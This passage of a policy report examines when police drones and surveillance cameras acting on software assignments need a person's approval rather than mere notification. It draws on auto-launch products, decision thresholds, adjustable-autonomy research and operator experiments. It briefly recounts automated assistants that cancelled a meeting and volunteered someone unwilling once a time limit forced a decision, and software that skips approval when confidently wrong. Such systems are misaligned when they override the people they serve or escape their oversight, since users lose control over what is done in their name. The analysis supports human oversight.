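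Flock911, as the surveillance company Flock Safety announced it in April 2025, also leaves the launch to a person. The company's announcement, published in Firehouse as *Flock 911 Aerodome Prompts Drone Launches During 9-1-1 Calls* (2025), describes a pilot who reads a live transcript of an emergency call and launches the drone with a mouse click. The drone then flies itself to the caller's location. One of the systems in Motorola Solutions' *The rise of Drone as First Responder (DFR)* automates slightly more by picking out words such as "gun" or "heart attack" in a call and suggesting a launch, which the pilot can accept or ignore.

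Other products can launch drones without a click. Motorola Solutions states that departments can set drones to take off as soon as a dispatcher enters a high-priority call. According to CJTTEC, Flock's Aerodome software can determine whether a 911 call needs a drone and send the nearest one. The software also receives gunshot alerts and number-plate matches, but CJTTEC describes automatic launch only for calls. A SoundThinking (2025) datasheet describes a drone taking off automatically on every ShotSpotter alert. Defense Advancement's *Autonomous Drone & Gunshot Detection System Enhances Public Safety Response* describes software that tries to filter out false alarms before launching the DefendEye drone from a tube.

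No American police department appears to have published an account of letting software launch drones on 911 calls, gunshot alerts or number-plate matches without a person making the decision. Miami Beach comes closest. CJTTEC reports that the department's pilots fly most missions by hand but that it launches drones autonomously in some urgent situations. It was also testing a system that still relies on an officer's request. When an officer asks for backup during a traffic stop, the officer's body camera transmits a location and a drone flies there.

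Skydio's *Omaha Police Department gets drones on scene in 90 seconds* describes ShotSpotter alerts as triggering the city's programme, but it is unclear whether the drone launches itself or a pilot sees the alert and launches it.

According to SoundThinking, Pueblo has the necessary link between microphones and drones but requires approval because it might be too windy to fly, the alert might be out of range, or there might be other missions in the area. Software could check wind and range without a person, and CJTTEC notes that some docks already have weather sensors. Someone may still need to judge which mission matters more. If departments require approval only for practical reasons like wind and range, they may well drop it as the software improves.

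Outside the United States, Uruguay's Ministry of the Interior has gone furthest towards automatic dispatch, at least on paper. DroneDJ's *Hear a gunshot?* (2026) reports a programme for the capital, Montevideo, in which a ShotSpotter alert can automatically dispatch a nearby drone. The news came from the software company FlytBase and gave no information on how many such flights had taken place or whether an operator could cancel one.

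Police drones are the main current example of the technology that notification needs, but they provide little evidence yet about how well notification works, because people still make most launch decisions. CJTTEC found that in most programmes a person monitors emergency calls and decides whether to launch. In Brookhaven, Georgia, an operator listens to the live call, runs through a mental checklist and asks a pilot on a rooftop to send the drone.

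### How quickly drones arrive

Most of the published times come from companies that sell the equipment or from police departments describing their own programmes.

| Programme or product | Launch | Arrival | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven police | Not given | 70 seconds on average | CJTTEC |
| Chula Vista police | Not given | 97 seconds on average, when the drone arrives first | DroneXL |
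| Chula Vista police | Not given | 2.5 minutes on average | Motorola Solutions |
| Omaha police | Within 20 seconds | Typically within 90 seconds | Skydio |
| ShotSpotter with a drone | Automatic | Often 1 to 3 minutes | SoundThinking |
| DefendEye | Under 10 seconds | Under 20 seconds | Defense Advancement |

Newer programmes advertise similar speeds. Sterling Heights, Michigan, can launch a drone in 20 seconds at best, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). Tucson forecasts that its drones will arrive in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's December report, *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026).

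None of these figures compares an automatic launch with one a person approved. Brookhaven's 70 seconds seem to start when the pilot gets permission to launch, which would leave out the time the operator spent listening to the call. The two averages for Chula Vista differ by almost a minute, probably because one covers only calls where the drone arrived before the officers.

The Flock911 announcement suggests that departments can save more time by letting pilots read 911 calls as they happen than by removing the pilot's approval. The company claims that in an armed robbery, several minutes can pass between the start of a 911 call and the moment anyone notifies the police, because the dispatcher has to question the caller and type up the answers. Reading the call live could save much of that time. Removing the approval would save only the few seconds the pilot takes to read and decide, unless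 the pilot was busy or away from the desk.

### When a notice gives real control

A notice gives the operator control only if there is time to act before the drone arrives. During a 70-second flight, a pilot can read the message, look at the map and turn the drone round. If DefendEye arrives in under 20 seconds, its operator would have very little time to do the same. Faster drones therefore make notification a weaker form of control, even though speed is the main reason for choosing notification over approval.

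The operator also needs to know what the software has assigned and why. A message like "Drone 2 to Fifth and Main" is not enough, because the pilot can't tell whether a single microphone alert or six frightened callers prompted it. SAPIENT partly meets this condition. Its alerts explain why the software considers someone a threat, and its map shows where the cameras are pointing, but an operator would have to work out why the software chose a particular camera and what that camera was doing before.

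The worst mistake may be to stop watching the place the sensor was covering. SAPIENT already estimates what might happen in an area before it sends that area's camera elsewhere, and could include the estimate in the notice. A complete message to a police pilot might read: "Drone 2 leaving stadium car park for gunshot alert at Fifth and Main. One alert, no 911 calls. Arrives in 70 seconds. Car park unwatched for 12 minutes." A pilot who knew that a crowd was about to leave the stadium would then have a good reason to cancel.

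Finally, a cancellation should last for some time, or until new information arrives. Otherwise, software that recalculates its plan every few seconds might send the same drone straight back, since nothing in its calculation has changed except that the drone is free again. The pilot also needs to know what the drone will do after a cancellation, because a drone that stops flying toward its target and pauses over somebody's garden may still be filming the garden.

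### One pilot with four drones

Critics of notification can object that a pilot with four drones will receive every notice but be unable to act on most of them. While the pilot deals with one drone, the other three continue the tasks the software assigned.

Skydio replies that its software does the flying, so the pilot has time to supervise. According to DroneXL, the pilot sees all the drones on one map, with live video from each, and can take manual control of any of them with one click. A single command can also make every drone pause, descend or return. Four drones don't necessarily mean four incidents, since one might be replacing another that is low on battery. The pilot then watches a single scene while the software brings the drone with the low battery home.

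This answers the part of the objection about the controls. A pilot who knows an assignment is wrong can stop it quickly. But the command that stops every drone is mainly for when a helicopter or light aircraft flies into the area, and using it to correct one bad assignment would interrupt three good ones. One click also doesn't help a pilot who hasn't noticed the mistake.

The FAA's approval gives only limited reassurance on this point. Zoldi, in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, reports that officials typically limit pilots to about four drones. The officials expect applicants to show that adding drones doesn't make a collision or an injury more likely, and that the pilot's situation awareness holds up as the workload grows. An applicant could show that its pilots reliably avoid other aircraft without showing that they would notice a drone following the wrong car.

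Miami Beach's experience suggests that operating even one drone can be demanding. CJTTEC reports that the department keeps at least two people on duty for its drone programme, one to fly and study the scene and the other to handle the radio. During the World Cup, Diaz rotated his pilots because he considered the work mentally taxing. Much of that effort went into watching for other aircraft and flying by hand, which better software could reduce. The pilots also had to understand what was happening on the ground, and that work would grow with each separate incident.

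The pilot may have little time to spare when reviewing assignments. Suppose the software sends four drones to four places at once, each flight takes 70 seconds, and the pilot needs 15 seconds to judge each assignment. The pilot finishes the fourth after 60 seconds, with 10 seconds to spare. If the pilot first spends 20 seconds steering one drone by hand, the fourth drone will start filming before the pilot has finished judging its assignment.

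Requiring approval would not give the pilot any more time, but any drone whose assignment the pilot hadn't reached would stay in its dock. Waiting may be the worse outcome if the call is about a shooting, but it is better if the assignment is to follow someone leaving a protest.

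## The case for deciding in advance which assignments need approval

A police department needs a standing rule if it wants to let a drone launch at once towards a reported shooting but require approval before a drone follows somebody home from a protest. People who favour standing rules think departments should require approval for some assignments and notification for others.

One argument for deciding in advance is the supervisor's workload. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising teams of drones and other machines, cites field studies from a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. One person supervised 100 robots, but that person's measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. The paper concludes that people should set the mission and its limits, handle exceptions, and give authorisation where it is needed, rather than steer each machine.

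Whoever writes a standing rule has to decide how much of a task to hand over to the software, when it should request approval, and what happens if nobody responds. Researchers have studied all three questions since the 1990s, though mostly outside surveillance.

### Delegation and the Playbook

In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) propose that an operator should instruct software the way a manager instructs a competent subordinate. They call their system Playbook, after a sports team's book of plays, because a coach can convey a goal and a rough method in a word or two and let the players work out the rest. The operator and the software share a model that breaks large tasks into smaller ones, so the operator can give broad or detailed instructions. In a prototype that Miller describes in *Delegation Architectures*, an operator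 could produce a complete mission plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or specify the plan down to single manoeuvres.

*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) is most relevant to cameras for how it attaches authority to tasks. It lists seven levels of authority. Its "approval" level matches this report's definition of approval, and its "override" level is close to notification. The paper separates override from "inform", where the operator is told what the software did but cannot stop it.

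The software can have a different level of authority over each part of a task. In Miller's example, the task is to fly over a target and photograph it. The software might need approval to launch an aircraft and have full authority over the route, but only recommend how to take the photograph. A police department could use the same idea to avoid some of the approval delay. Its drone could leave for an address at once with the camera facing the horizon, and the pilot could decide during the flight whether it may film on arrival.

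Miller also distinguishes five kinds of instruction: a goal, a plan, something to avoid, something to include, and a policy. A policy ranks outcomes in advance, for circumstances that nobody can foresee in detail. SAPIENT's zone rankings are policies, whereas "Don't film upstairs windows" is something to avoid. The distinction matters because software can trade one ranked outcome against another. However, Miller's scheme requires the subordinate to avoid a forbidden action only "if possible", and otherwise to report that it could not. A department would presumably want the drone to give up the task rather than film upstairs windows.

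There is some evidence that sharing the work this way helps. In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues had 40 people assign simulated drones to search tasks after a disaster. In one version, people made every assignment by hand. In the other, software proposed a plan, and when a person set one drone's task, the software replanned the others around it. If a drone dropped out, the software suggested a new plan, but a person had to check it and put it into effect. Participants had less work with the shared version and replanned better. The study did not test a version in which the new plan took effect automatically, so it supports sharing the work but does not show that the approval step was worthwhile.

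Miller himself points out in *Trust and Delegation* (2014) that delegation has a weakness, because no set of instructions can be complete. A football captain doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot the opposing players, because everyone on the field shares assumptions that no rule book states. Software shares few of them. An officer told to keep a car in view would probably hesitate if it stopped outside a school, while a drone might hover over the playground. A standing rule should therefore require approval for any kind of assignment it does not mention.

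### Horvitz's thresholds for acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out when software should ask the user before acting. Its test case is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. LookOut could then open the calendar, ask first, or do nothing.

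Each choice has one value if the user wants the help and another if not. Where *p* is the probability that the user wants it, the expected value of acting is

*p* × (value of acting when wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when unwanted)

The other two choices have the same form, and the software takes whichever comes out highest. Suppose a microphone picks up a noise behind a warehouse, and the software estimates the probability that the operator would want a camera to turn there. These values are invented:

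| | Operator wants the look | Operator does not |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the camera | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.8 |

Doing nothing has the highest expected value when the probability is below 20%, asking is best between 20% and 75%, and turning the camera is best above 75%. If the operator is busy, a question is more disruptive. When both values for asking fall by 0.1 as a result, the range in which asking is best shrinks to between 30% and 62.5%. The software then turns the camera without asking between 62.5% and 75%, and does nothing between 20% and 30%, where it would previously have asked.

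A designer can skip such a table and let users set the two thresholds directly, as Horvitz did. A supervisor could set them for each kind of place, for example by letting cameras turn to gates without asking at 75% but always requiring approval for homes.

Two features of LookOut need changing before anyone applies it to surveillance. First, its values are those of the user, who is not the person on camera. The New York helicopter crew who filmed a couple on a balcony very much wanted to look, so any values for a camera would have to include the harm to whoever it shows. Second, if the user didn't answer, LookOut waited for a while, longer if the user probably wanted help, and then withdrew with an apologetic gesture. Treating silence as a refusal is right for following a person but could be wrong for a gunshot alert.

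### Plans for when nobody answers

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe learning from experience how much depends on what software does when a person doesn't answer. Their research institute at the University of Southern California gave staff software assistants, each called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered people for talks and ordered lunch. The first version learned from its user which decisions to make itself and which to refer to the user. When it referred a decision, it waited indefinitely for an answer, and colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether the missing person was coming.

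The team then added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday decided by itself if the user had not answered. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the limit forced it to choose. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he was unwilling to give. In both cases Friday had handed the decision to the user because it was not good at making it, and waiting five minutes did not improve its ability to do so.

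Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of who decides and for how long. They write H(5)A for a plan that gives the human five minutes and then gives the decision to the software agent. A plan can also include a step that buys time, such as moving the meeting back by 15 minutes. To compare plans, they take the expected quality of a decision at each moment, subtract the cost of having waited until then, and average over the times at which the person might answer. For a plan that takes the decision back at time *T*, the expected value is

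∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) [*Q*person(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S* [*Q*software(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

*P*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, *Q* is the quality of the decision, *W* is the cost of waiting, and *S* is the chance that no answer has come by *T*. A plan with a time limit is good only if the last bracket is good. The decision should not return to software that decides badly, however long the person takes to answer.

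All the arrangements in the earlier sections are plans of this kind. Approval is a plan that leaves the final decision to a person, while a veto window lets the software go ahead if nobody objects. Other plans can be more useful than either. Suppose a drone is filming a march and its software proposes to follow a man who has left. The software could ask the pilot while the drone stays with the crowd, ask a supervisor if the pilot hasn't answered after 20 seconds, and drop the idea if the supervisor doesn't answer either. For a gunshot alert, it might ask, wait ten seconds, and launch the drone if nobody answers. How long a veto window should be depends on how quickly requests queue up.

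The institute ran the new version around the clock for months, and it made thousands of these decisions. Scerri and colleagues report that the decisions were consistently sensible, but they were judging their own system, and a mistake about a meeting is easy to correct. Users still wanted guarantees, so the team had to add "safety constraints", which let a user forbid a particular action or require that the decision be left to them, whatever the calculation recommended.

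### Asking less when the operator is busy

More recent work tries to account for the operator's workload. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, studied software that sorts objects on a radar screen into hostile and non-hostile and can refer some of them to a person. They assume that people make more mistakes as they receive more cases. They prove that, for any given number of referrals, the software should refer the cases where a person's answer most reduces the expected loss.

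In the experiment, the penalty was 12 for missing a hostile object and 8 for a false alarm. If the software estimates a 40% chance that an object is hostile, its expected penalty is 4.8 whichever label it chooses. A person who followed the experiment's instructions perfectly would catch 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6% of the others, for an expected penalty of about 0.8. Referring the object to that person would therefore lower the expected penalty by about 4. At a 5% chance, referral would lower it by less than 0.2. The software should refer the doubtful object and label the other one itself.

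Fourteen people then worked through two-minute rounds. In some rounds the software had chosen the cases in this way, and in others it had picked them at random. Results were significantly better when the software had chosen the cases, but random selection is a weak baseline. The researchers had also based their estimates of human accuracy on an earlier group from which they removed 10 of 28 participants for finishing too few tasks, so the estimates describe only people who could keep up. A simulation result is more useful for control rooms: sending the same number of well-chosen cases every round worked almost as well as varying the number. This suggests that operators can have a steady workload with little loss in performance.

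Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested a similar idea on a real four-legged robot. Twenty people supervised the robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking the objects it had detected. With fixed triggers, such as standing still for 12 seconds, the robot sent an average of 17.0 alerts per ten-minute session. With a policy that had learned when help was likely to be useful, it sent 10.7 and explored 678 square metres instead of 596. The learned policy also reduced people's workload, but it did not increase their trust in the robot.

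The learned policy counted help as useful if the robot explored more ground afterwards. If camera software learned from a similar measure, such as how long it kept a target in view, its training would not teach it to ask whether it should be following the target at all. Methods like this can reduce requests for help, but someone has to write a rule requiring the requests that protect the people under observation.

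Other researchers want to track fatigue directly. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built software that refers fewer cases as a person tires, but they tested it with simulated people. They also assumed that only referred cases are tiring, which would not be true for an operator who reads notices about all the others. The US Air Force has funded an "Autonomous Manager" that would move surveillance tasks between an analyst and software according to the analyst's performance and bodily signs of workload. Mobility Engineering's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes tests in simulation only.

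Software that tracks an operator's fatigue or workload takes over more of the work when the operator is tired or overloaded, which in policing may be during a riot or a chase. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, warn that these automatic changes may be unwarranted, which can cancel out their benefit. A department could let the software adjust how many routine assignments reach the operator based on workload. But when an assignment needs approval because it could do serious harm, a busy operator is a reason to wait or ask somebody else.

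### A rule for when to ask

Anyone writing a standing rule has to compare approval with notification for each kind of assignment. The comparison needs nine quantities. The values below are invented, and the letters are unrelated to those in H(5)A.

| Symbol | Meaning | Drone films a street | Drone follows a person home |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that the assignment is wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 |
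| *c* | Chance that an operator asked to approve rejects a wrong one | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| *n* | Chance that a notified operator cancels a wrong one | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *H* | Harm of a wrong one left to run | 100 | 200 |
| *h* | Harm of a wrong one before cancellation | 20 | 80 |
| *D* | Loss from delaying a right one | 2 | 2 |
| *r* | Chance of rejecting a right one | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| *B* | Benefit lost by rejecting a right one | 10 | 10 |
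| *A* | Extra attention that asking takes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under approval, a wrong assignment goes ahead only if the operator fails to reject it, so the expected harm is (1 − *c*)*H*. Under notification, the operator either cancels it after it has done some harm or lets it run, so the expected harm is *nh* + (1 − *n*)*H*. The difference, (*c* − *n*)*H* + *nh*, is the expected harm that asking for approval prevents. If operators were as likely to cancel a wrong assignment as to reject one, the difference would be *nh*, as in the simpler formula in the case for approval.

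Asking about a right assignment delays it, and sometimes the operator rejects it by mistake. Every request also takes attention, whether the assignment is right or wrong. So it is better to ask when

*q* [(*c* − *n*)*H* + *nh*] > (1 − *q*)(*D* + *rB*) + *A*

For the drone that films a street, the left side is 0.05 × (30 + 8) = 1.9 and the right side is 0.95 × 2.2 + 0.5 = 2.59, so notification is better. For the drone that follows a person home, the left side rises to 0.05 × (60 + 32) = 4.6 and the right side stays at 2.59, so the software should ask for approval.

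With the other numbers held fixed, asking for approval of street assignments becomes worthwhile once about 7% of them are wrong, while asking before following someone home becomes worthwhile at about 3%. Asking before following someone is worthwhile only if operators reject at least about half of the wrong assignments put to them, and only experiments can show how often they do.

The reason for the assignment can matter as much as its type. If the man walking away has just shot somebody, losing sight of him could be disastrous. With *D* at 20 and *B* at 100, the right side is about 21, and the drone should follow him at once.

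Horvitz's third choice, doing nothing, would here mean forbidding the assignment. Using the numbers in the table, assignments to follow people home lose an average of 7.6 each under notification and 5.6 under approval. Forbidding them would lose 9.5, because 95% of them were right and each of those was worth 10. But if more than about 11% were wrong, forbidding them would be better than requiring approval, because operators would approve too many bad ones. A department that keeps finding mistakes among approved assignments may need to ban that type of assignment rather than rely on operators to be more careful.

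The rule is approximate because it treats an unanswered request as a rejection and ignores correct assignments that a notified operator cancels by mistake. Its largest weakness is that people would disagree about *H*. A police chief and a marcher would put very different numbers on being followed home, and the result depends on whose number is used. Whoever writes the rule must at least state a figure that other people can dispute. The rule applies only to assignments that the law already permits, because no figure can make an unlawful assignment lawful.

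### Sorting assignments

Most departments could not estimate nine quantities for every kind of assignment, but they could judge four things that largely determine those quantities: what the camera will watch, how long it will watch, how intrusive that is, and what will go unwatched meanwhile.

| Assignment | Target | Duration | Intrusiveness | Coverage lost | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
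| Turn a spare camera to a gate | Place | Seconds | Low | None | Notification |
| Take the only camera off a secure area | Place | Minutes | Low | High | Approval |
| Send a drone to a gunshot alert | Street | Minutes | Medium | One drone | Notification |
| Zoom in until a face is recognisable | Person | Seconds | High | Little | Approval |
| Circle over a protest | Crowd | Hours | High | One drone | Approval, with a written reason |
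| Follow a person who leaves the protest | Person | Open-ended | Very high | The crowd | Approval by someone who did not request it |
| Anything the rule does not name | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Approval |

An assignment's duration alone is a poor guide to whether it needs approval. Zooming in on a face takes a second or two, but one clear frame is enough to identify somebody, so nearly all the harm comes before anyone can cancel. Because SAPIENT's cameras set their own zoom, approving where they point would not cover zooming in. Moving the only camera off a secure area needs approval even though it invades nobody's privacy, because the harm happens in the area left unwatched.

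Sending a drone in response to the gunshot alert could require either approval or only notification. Notification is appropriate if the drone is not already watching something important and the flight is long enough for the pilot to turn it back. On a very short flight, it may be better to let the drone leave at once but keep its camera pointed at the horizon until the pilot approves filming.

A Dutch design for naval surveillance comes close to a table like this. Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing by Degree* that the software's authority to act should depend on how sensitive the action is. Their uncrewed boats carry out background manoeuvres on their own and notify the operator afterwards, but wait for a person's decision on actions that are critical for safety or could escalate a conflict. Commanders choose these settings before the mission and can lock some actions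 so that nobody can make them automatic during it. The researchers warn that operators may lose track of which actions are automatic. Only four naval experts have evaluated the designs, two for the early versions and two for the mixed one.

The lock is weaker than it first appears because "human-approved execution" in this design also covers actions that start when a visible countdown runs out. The operator can veto the action during the countdown, but a distracted operator could "approve" a critical action by doing nothing. A standing rule has to specify, for each kind of assignment, whether no response counts as approval.

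### When the software sorts its own cases

A rule that requires approval before a drone follows a person works only if something detects that the drone is doing so. Usually that will be the same software that assigns the drone. A camera could keep a woman in view across a car park through a series of separate "look at" commands, each lasting a few seconds and none labelled as following. Waiving approval for armed suspects is worse, because the software could skip approval if it mistook a phone for a gun.

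The methods for deciding when to ask a person have the same problem. Horvitz's thresholds and the referrals that Kaza and colleagues tested both rely on the software's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, so software that is wrong but 95% confident will not ask.

*Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, describes a separate layer of software that makes no recommendations. It checks every proposed action against fixed limits, such as the edges of a permitted area or the need for human authorisation, and blocks any action that breaks them. The article is the company's account of its own approach and reports no tests, but the idea is sound for anything the layer can measure without interpreting a picture. A rule that no drone may leave the area of the march without approval would stop most pursuits, however the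 program proposing them had labelled them. Limits on height, zoom and time over one spot would work in the same way.

Such limits are crude. They would stop a drone from leaving the march even for a good reason, but they would not stop it from following one marcher inside the permitted area. To catch that, a department needs people to review the assignments the software made without approval. A supervisor could check a random sample of them and count how many should have needed approval. The sample has to be random because checking only the assignments the software flagged as doubtful would miss the errors it made with high confidence.

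### Drift towards automation

Standing rules also tend to loosen. A department might exempt gunshot alerts from approval, then robberies, then every emergency call, each time because the last exemption seemed to cause no trouble. Operators may also stop applying a rule that hasn't formally changed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve everything as a formality, the software has more autonomy in practice than the policy states.

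Operators have changed how they work without any change in the rules. In one experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, 23 people guided three simulated robots to a series of goals. The researchers expected participants to send each robot to a goal in turn, but when the work became too demanding, participants spread the robots out and ignored goals that were far from any robot. This was a sensible way to cope, but nobody had designed the system for it.

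A department can measure this kind of drift. *Agent Reliability Profiles* recommends recording how long approvals take and how many proposals people change or reject. A low rejection rate may mean that the operators are careless or that the software is good, so the paper also suggests slipping in plausible but wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. A police department could test its pilots with an invented assignment every week or so.

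The argument that loosening is sometimes right is harder to answer. As software improves, *q* falls. If 2% of the assignments to follow somebody home were wrong instead of 5%, the left side of the rule would be 1.84 and the right side about 2.66, so notification would be better. Supporters of standing rules can't object to that result in principle, because it follows from their own reasoning.

They can object to how a department arrives at the 2%. A person whom a drone follows home by mistake will often never know, so a lack of complaints is hardly evidence that mistakes are rare. The best evidence is the record of which assignments operators rejected and why, but the department stops adding to it once it drops approval. A department that wants to loosen its rule could still require approval for one in ten of the assignments it has exempted, which would show whether mistakes were increasing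 again. It could also give each exemption an expiry date, so that someone has to justify and sign each renewal.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that software which gains more autonomy must still respect the limits its user has chosen. Suppose a city council has decided that no drone may follow a person without approval. A good safety record is a reason for the council to reconsider, but neither the software nor the police department should change the setting itself, however low the error rate.

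### Many small looks

A standing rule applies to each assignment separately, but the harm to a person can come from all of them together. A town might have 40 cameras, each allowed to watch any passer-by for ten seconds without approval. A woman who walks across town in half an hour and passes all of them is watched for less than seven minutes in total, and no single look reveals much. Together, the looks show where she started, which way she went, where she stopped and where she ended up. The fortieth look does more harm than the first because it completes the route, but the rule gives both the same *H*.

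A software assistant at the University of Southern California, called a Friday, once made the same kind of mistake. It delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Each delay correctly applied a rule it had learned, but the result was absurd. Scerri and colleagues had to make the software plan ahead and account for the total disruption from the whole sequence of delays.

The obvious equivalent for cameras is an allowance. For example, the software could look at the same person three times within an hour before needing approval for the next look. This is easy within the view of one drone or camera, because the software already tracks each moving figure and can add up the seconds. It is much harder across 40 cameras, because the software has to recognise that the woman at the station is the same woman who was at the market. A system that can recognise everybody in order to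 limit tracking already has most of what it needs to track them.

A department could avoid this without counting looks at each person. It could keep the records from different cameras apart, delete them within hours unless somebody gives a reason to keep them, and require approval before any person or program joins them. The cameras would still collect the forty looks, and an officer with approval could still reconstruct the woman's route that afternoon. But combining the looks into a record of her movements would need a person's approval, and requests would be rare enough for that person to consider each one properly.

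## Whether people catch bad assignments

Requiring approval to link the records of 40 cameras protects the woman who crossed town only if the approver refuses bad requests. Every arrangement that keeps an operator involved likewise depends on the operator stopping bad assignments. The rule for deciding when to ask relies on two invented figures, that operators reject 70% of wrong assignments when their approval is required and cancel 40% when they are only notified. The experiments that might provide measured figures mostly used simulators of armed drones or airliners, and their results do not clearly favour approval or notification.

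### Two experiments with up to four drones

The best experimental support for approval comes from Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, who in 2002 had people look for targets with up to four simulated drones. They compared manual control, approval and management by exception, and varied the quality of the software's advice. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that people performed best and understood the situation best under approval. But Ruff, Draper and others found no difference in a 2004 follow-up.

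Cummings and Mitchell place Ruff's "management by exception" at level 6 of the ten-level scale, which makes it a veto window. So the 2002 result favours approval over a veto window and is weaker evidence about notification.

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology seems to point the other way. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones that were destroying a list of targets on a tight schedule. Nine of the 12 were air force officers or officer cadets. There were four groups of three, each with different help:

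| Group | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Showed the schedule as a table |
| Timeline | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Suggestions | Also predicted busy periods and suggested delaying particular strikes |
| Veto window | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator refused within 30 seconds |

Each participant worked through two 30-minute sessions, a calm one with seven unexpected changes and a busy one with 13. A change might be a new target, a new danger area or a drone that had to return home.

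The veto-window group kept its drones waiting least and did best on several other measures. But its overall score was significantly better only than that of the group with suggestions, and only in the busy session. According to the experiment's summary, the veto-window group also had "a greater number of catastrophic events", in which a drone destroyed a friendly target.

The detailed results give much weaker grounds for that warning. Participants wrongly destroyed eight targets, one in the calm session and seven in the busy one. Of the four groups, the manual group made the most of these mistakes and the veto-window group the second most, but the differences were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878). If the arrangements had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 88% of the time.

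Three people per group is too few to detect anything but an enormous effect. Each participant nominally had three chances to destroy a wrong target in the busy session, so each group had nine. If two groups were equally careful, a gap as large as three mistakes to one would still occur by chance more than half the time.

The effect of a busy session is clearer. Participants destroyed a wrong target on about 19% of their nominal chances in the busy session (7 of 36) and 4% in the calm one (1 of 24), a significant difference. The true rates were probably higher, because a participant who never got a drone to the target had no chance to destroy it by mistake. Whichever arrangement a control room picks, its operators will probably miss more bad assignments when they are busy.

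Mitchell and colleagues also left approval (level 5) out of the experiment because they considered it similar to the levels on either side. That was reasonable for a study of workload, but the experiment therefore cannot show whether approval would have prevented any of the eight mistakes. In the three groups without a veto window, people fired the weapons themselves.

### What an armed task can show about cameras

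All eight mistakes happened because the drone's plan still included a target that commanders had removed from the list. The participant received a chat message about the removal, with an alert sound, but someone had to connect the message with the plan and change it. In the veto-window group, the software kept preparing to fire because nobody had entered the change.

Camera software makes the same kind of mistake when it follows a friendly patrol whose route nobody has entered, and the only safeguard is an operator who hears the patrol on the radio. So although the experiment's task involved weapons, it is useful evidence about a type of mistake that better software would not remove.

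The experiment is poor evidence about how often operators would miss such a mistake with cameras. Its software carried out a plan that people had made, whereas assignment software also makes the plan. A mistake with a weapon also can't be corrected once it fires, while an operator who misses the start of a bad surveillance assignment may still notice it a minute later. On the other hand, people may pay less attention to a camera turning than to a weapon arming.

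Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a veto window may be unacceptable for weapons, but that more automation may suit reconnaissance, which they consider more passive and less risky. They reason that a missed mistake does less harm in reconnaissance. That is true when a camera is assigned to watch an empty gate, but not when a marcher is followed home.

The veto-window group also correctly stopped the software from arming or firing 13 times. They used the cancel box five times, and the other eight times they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that participants understood the problem rather than clicking whatever appeared. Removing the target also fixed the cause of the problem. Similarly, a police pilot who removes a wrong address from the list of incidents stops the software from sending the next drone there, while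 a pilot who only cancels the flight may have to cancel it again.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Cummings and Mitchell treat the group that received suggestions as the nearest equivalent of Ruff's approval group, and it did worst of the four groups in the busy session. But the software suggested only when to delay a strike. Nobody had to approve an attack that the software had proposed, so the group's poor score is weak evidence about approval.

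One reason for the poor score is that the software's advice was not fully reliable. A suggested delay always solved the intended clash but sometimes created another later on. Predictions of busy periods were good for the next five minutes but much less dependable 10 to 15 minutes ahead. The display did not show this difference, and under pressure participants treated all the predictions as equally likely.

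In *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, a review of research on drone operators, McCarley and Wickens report that software can improve people's performance if it is right more than about 80% of the time, although they warn that this threshold is far from absolute. Such software may help on average but still make far too many mistakes for an operator to catch. If it makes 240 assignments an hour for two busy cameras and 80% are right, 48 an hour are wrong.

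Time pressure matters too. The four groups in the MIT experiment did about equally well in the calm session and differed only in the busy one. The simulation ran about four times faster than a real mission, so a slower experiment might show that the arrangement hardly matters.

The display affected what participants noticed. The software highlighted future busy periods, and the group with suggestions tried to rearrange the whole schedule to get rid of them. Participants in that group and the timeline group often watched the timeline and neglected the map. They flew drones through danger areas that the map showed plainly, and sometimes tried to fire at a target when the drone was somewhere else. The manual group had to keep comparing times on one screen with the clock on another, so they looked at both. An attractive list of pending approvals could distract a camera operator from the pictures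 in the same way.

### Drones that waited because nobody noticed

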